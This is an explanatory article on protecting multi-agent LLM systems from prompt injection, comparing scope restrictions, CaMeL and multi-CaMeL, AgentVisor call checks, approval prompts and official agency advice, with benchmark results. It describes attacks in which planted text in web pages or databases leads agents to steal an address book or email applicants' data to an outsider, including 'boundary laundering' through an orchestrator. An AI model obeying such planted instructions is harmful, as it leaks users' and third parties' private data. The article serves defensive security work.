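The web reader has no access to a mailbox, so nothing on a web page can make it send an email, even if an attacker completely fools the model. The surrounding software enforces this limit. An instruction to ask before sending is much weaker, because a hijacked model can ignore it. Limits also protect a subagent only if the software actually applies them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code described a restriction on workflow subagents that the product didn't apply.

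Removing tools from individual agents won't stop the address-book theft, however, because the email sender needs both the mailbox and the address book to invite the staff. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore restricts combinations of actions as well as single ones. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the pairs of actions that must not both happen in one session (X). Software outside the models checks every action against the scope. When one agent gives work to another, the software combines the sender's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

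S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent calls another, the recipient keeps only the permissions that both agents have and is bound by every prohibition on either. If a hijacked web reader called the email sender, the email sender couldn't send anything, because the web reader has no permission to send email. The design limits what a call can do instead of listing which agents may call which others.

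The orchestrator has to hold every permission it passes on, so narrowing the subagents' permissions wouldn't by itself stop a theft that goes through the orchestrator. To stop such a theft, the defender would have to ban any session from both opening the address book and emailing an outside address. The ban blocks the final email, but it also prevents the fleet from inviting the staff and emailing the restaurant in one job, so the manager would have to split the request in two.

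In the main tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action straight after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than trying to fool a model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, the success rate of data theft fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task. A check against the job's declared purpose reduced other kinds of harm without eliminating them. Successful destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and successful manipulation fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

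AgentDojo tests one agent at a time. Muruaga separately tested the rules for passing on authority, in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. The guarantee covers only the combinations somebody thought to ban, and it assumes the attacker can't spread the theft over several sessions. The software doesn't check the details of each action, so a permitted email could still go to the wrong restaurant.

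Someone also has to choose the right permissions for each job. *CAPMAS* (2026) automates this by matching the wording of a request to a set of permissions before any agent starts. In a system with more than 3,100 functions, it chose exactly the right set over 90% of the time, and it cut unnecessary permissions by 99.5% compared with giving agents all the user's rights. In the remaining cases, up to one in ten, agents would start with too much access or too little. Starting with narrow permissions matters because, according to *SoK*, revoking an agent's authority may not recover credentials it has already passed on.

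### Keeping strangers' text away from the mailbox

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this rule, five of which would suit the dinner fleet.

| Design | How the dinner fleet would use it | What hidden text could still do | What becomes harder |
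|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The orchestrator picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, because no agent reads it | Comparing restaurants at all |
| Plan, then execute | The orchestrator fixes every step before any agent opens a web page | Change the choice of restaurant or the wording of the email | Adding a step when the restaurant turns out to be full |
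| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each page and returns only set fields, such as price and number of seats | Give false values for its own restaurant | Judging anything that doesn't fit a field, such as atmosphere |
| Dual LLM | A model with no tools reads the pages, and the planning model uses its answers without seeing them | Corrupt those answers | Reacting to something unexpected on a page |
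| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a short program for the whole job, which then runs on the web pages | Corrupt values, or influence which of the program's branches runs | Handling a case that the program doesn't cover |

The remaining design, context minimisation, removes the user's words from the model's context once the model has acted on them. It guards mainly against hostile users.

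Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to reduce an email and calendar assistant's usefulness only slightly, because the choice and order of its actions seldom need to depend on what strangers have written. The dinner request suits a fixed plan less well, because the web pages determine which restaurant to email and whether a large group has to phone instead.

In the dinner fleet, the web reader's summary can contain anything. A fixed format would remove much of that risk. If the summary could hold only a price, a number of seats and a choice from a list of known restaurants, it could not include a request for the address book.

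### When protected agents pass on a planted order

CaMeL, a 2025 defence for single agents, implements the code-then-execute design. One model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any outside data, and a second model with no tools processes the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fleet is safe if every agent uses CaMeL, and found that it isn't.

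Peters-Gill and colleagues built a fleet with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the text as data and kept to their programs. But the orchestrator then pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so it wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

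They also prove that if a fleet has more than one agent and any of its tools returns untrusted text, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee that outsiders won't change what the fleet does. The proof assumes that agents can use the result of one call when making another, as they must in almost any useful fleet.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every handoff two channels, one for the instruction that the receiving agent's planning model reads and one for values from tools, which the planning model can use but not read. Software tracks where each value came from and blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. This is a stronger record of origin than the signed messages in Paul and Nandy's tests, which gave no protection against hostile tool outputs.

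In the dinner fleet, the orchestrator could still tell the email sender to send a booking request to a stored address. The planted instruction asking for the address book would arrive only as sealed data, and the model that decides what the email sender does would never read it. For the same reason, the email sender couldn't respond to a genuine note on the restaurant's page asking groups to fill in a separate form, unless the plan already allowed for such a form.

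In their main test, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, and each figure is based on 949 attempts.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
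| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but about nine of 4,745 attacks. The ones that got through all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped those too. The benchmark's attacks weren't written to exploit handoffs between agents, so an attacker who knew about this weakness would probably succeed more often against separately protected agents.

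The researchers also repeated the OMNI-LEAK theft against agents with individual protection, and it failed in all five trials. Five trials are too few to show much, because at GPT-4.1 mini's original rate of about one theft in six questions, an unprotected fleet would have a 40% chance of avoiding a theft in all five. The better reason to expect protection is that the theft requires the database agent to open a private table that does not appear in its program.

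All these tests were run without CaMeL's optional rules about which data may go to whom. They therefore show that hidden text couldn't add a step to the plan, but they don't rule out that it could corrupt an existing step. For example, a restaurant's page could still supply the attacker's address as the place to send the booking.

### Approval at the moment of sending

If the manager approves the orchestrator's plan to email the restaurant, that approval doesn't cover the recipient or attachments, so a corrupted email can still fit the plan. If the mail service requires the manager's approval for each email, no agent can send one without it. The approval prompt should take the recipient and attachments from the mail software, since an agent's summary could leave out an important detail.

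Requiring human approval makes it harder to leave the fleet working alone, and sending 30 personal invitations could trigger 30 approval prompts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think users would accept reviewing emails at a desktop computer but would find it much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reviewer could miss stolen data encoded in invisible characters. Exempting emails to colleagues would reduce the number of prompts, but an attacker could then use the fleet to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, so human approval is best kept for rare actions that the fleet can't undo.

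Software can check the rest. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, use a small model to examine every tool call before it runs. The checker receives the agent's standing instructions, the user's request, a short record of earlier actions and the proposed call. Like the automated check in Claude Code, it doesn't receive the web page. It checks three things:

- whether this agent should be using the tool at all
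- whether the action serves the user's request
- whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified.

If a call fails the check, the checker returns the reason and the agent gets one chance to propose another call. Emailing the address book to a stranger should fail, because booking a table doesn't require it. A false booking address is harder to catch, because the manager never named a restaurant.

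With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentVisor cut the success rate of the most effective indirect attack from 45.1% to 0.7%. The other six attacks worked less than 4% of the time even without a defence. The headline attack success rate across the study is 0.65%. Without an attack, the average task took 9.1 seconds with AgentVisor, compared with 6.5 seconds without it.

The design could be weaker in practice because the agent's second proposal runs without another check. Ying and colleagues also tested only single agents, whereas the email sender takes its instructions from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator has already repeated the planted order, a checker that compares the email with the orchestrator's instruction will find that they match.

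The checker therefore needs the manager's original request. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a way to supply it. A separate agent reads only that request and the list of available tools, and writes a rule for each tool before any other agent starts work. The fleet can apply those rules directly to every call, or pass them from agent to agent, with each agent allowed to tighten but not loosen them. Every call is allowed, refused or sent to the user. The user's approval covers only the rule and scope in question, so approving the booking email would not approve an email containing the address book.

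### What the protection costs

People delegate so that a subagent can work out the details itself. Tight limits reduce that freedom, and if they block too much legitimate work, there is little point in delegating. Measurements of how much legitimate work is lost vary widely.

| Design | Attack success without and with it | Fall in completed tasks | Mainly tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVisor | 45.1% and 0.7%, for the most effective indirect attack on GPT-4o | 1.45 percentage points | Single agents |
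| Muruaga's scopes | 75% to 100% and 0%, for data theft on AgentDojo | 8.6 or 13.9 points, depending on the setting | Single agents |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% and 0%, averaged over five models | About 25 points on average, 14 for the two strongest models | Fleets |

These rows don't give a fair ranking, because the tests used different models, attacks and tasks. AgentVisor's small loss is also uncertain. It is the average of a 2.9-point fall in the direct injection tests and no fall on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo scores without attacks are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 tasks, so the test could have missed a real loss of several points.

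Multi-CaMeL's losses were measured on AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark in which an orchestrator directs four specialists. A loss of 25 points would defeat the purpose of many fleets. But 21.6 of those points came from using CaMeL inside each agent, because it makes the agent plan its work before seeing any data. Restricting what agents may pass to one another added only 3.2 points, and less than one point for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

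Agents can also complete more of their tasks if they're allowed to try again after a defense blocks a bad call. When Ying and colleagues tested AgentVisor, agents under indirect attack completed 13.3% of their users' tasks with no retry and 66.7% with one. A defender can also put the tightest limits on the agents with the most privileges. The web reader can browse as freely as before if its summary has a fixed format and the email sender doesn't follow instructions from the web.

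A strong model may not need this protection. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on that benchmark CaMeL's lost tasks brought no measurable gain in safety. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model in large-scale tests. A manager who only books dinners might reasonably rely on the model and an approval prompt. For a fleet that can reach payroll records, a limit that holds even when the model fails could be worth losing one task in seven.

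### What official bodies ask for

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. It recommends all four kinds of protection:

- **Permissions.** Give each agent the minimum it needs, and check its authority at every request instead of once at the start. Agents must not change their own privileges.
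- **Separation.** Divide duties among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire.
- **Approval.** Designers or operators, not the agents, decide which actions need a human's consent.
- **Records.** Log all exchanges between agents, record who granted each delegation, and stop agents from altering the logs.

The dinner fleet fits the suggested roles almost exactly. Some of the other advice would be difficult to follow literally. The agencies give outgoing network connections as an example of an action that may need human approval, which could mean a prompt for every page the web reader opens. They suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions. This may not be reliable, since Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators often acted on a harmful subagent's response even when another subagent contradicted it. The agencies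 also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and put containing risk ahead of efficiency.

Researchers, companies and government bodies who met in Singapore in May 2026 want whoever operates the orchestration layer to be responsible for keeping oversight coherent across the whole chain when agents delegate to subagents or work across several organisations. That is difficult if the fleet uses another firm's booking agent, because the operator may not be able to see what that agent does. The operator can still control what the orchestrator sends to the booking agent and treat its reply as untrusted text.

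None of this advice is binding. The agencies word their measures as recommendations, as did the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) when it repeated the points about permissions and approval in July. The EU AI Act is law, but it requires human oversight and automatic event logs only for high-risk systems, and neither requirement makes a company separate the agents that read outside content from those that act on private data.
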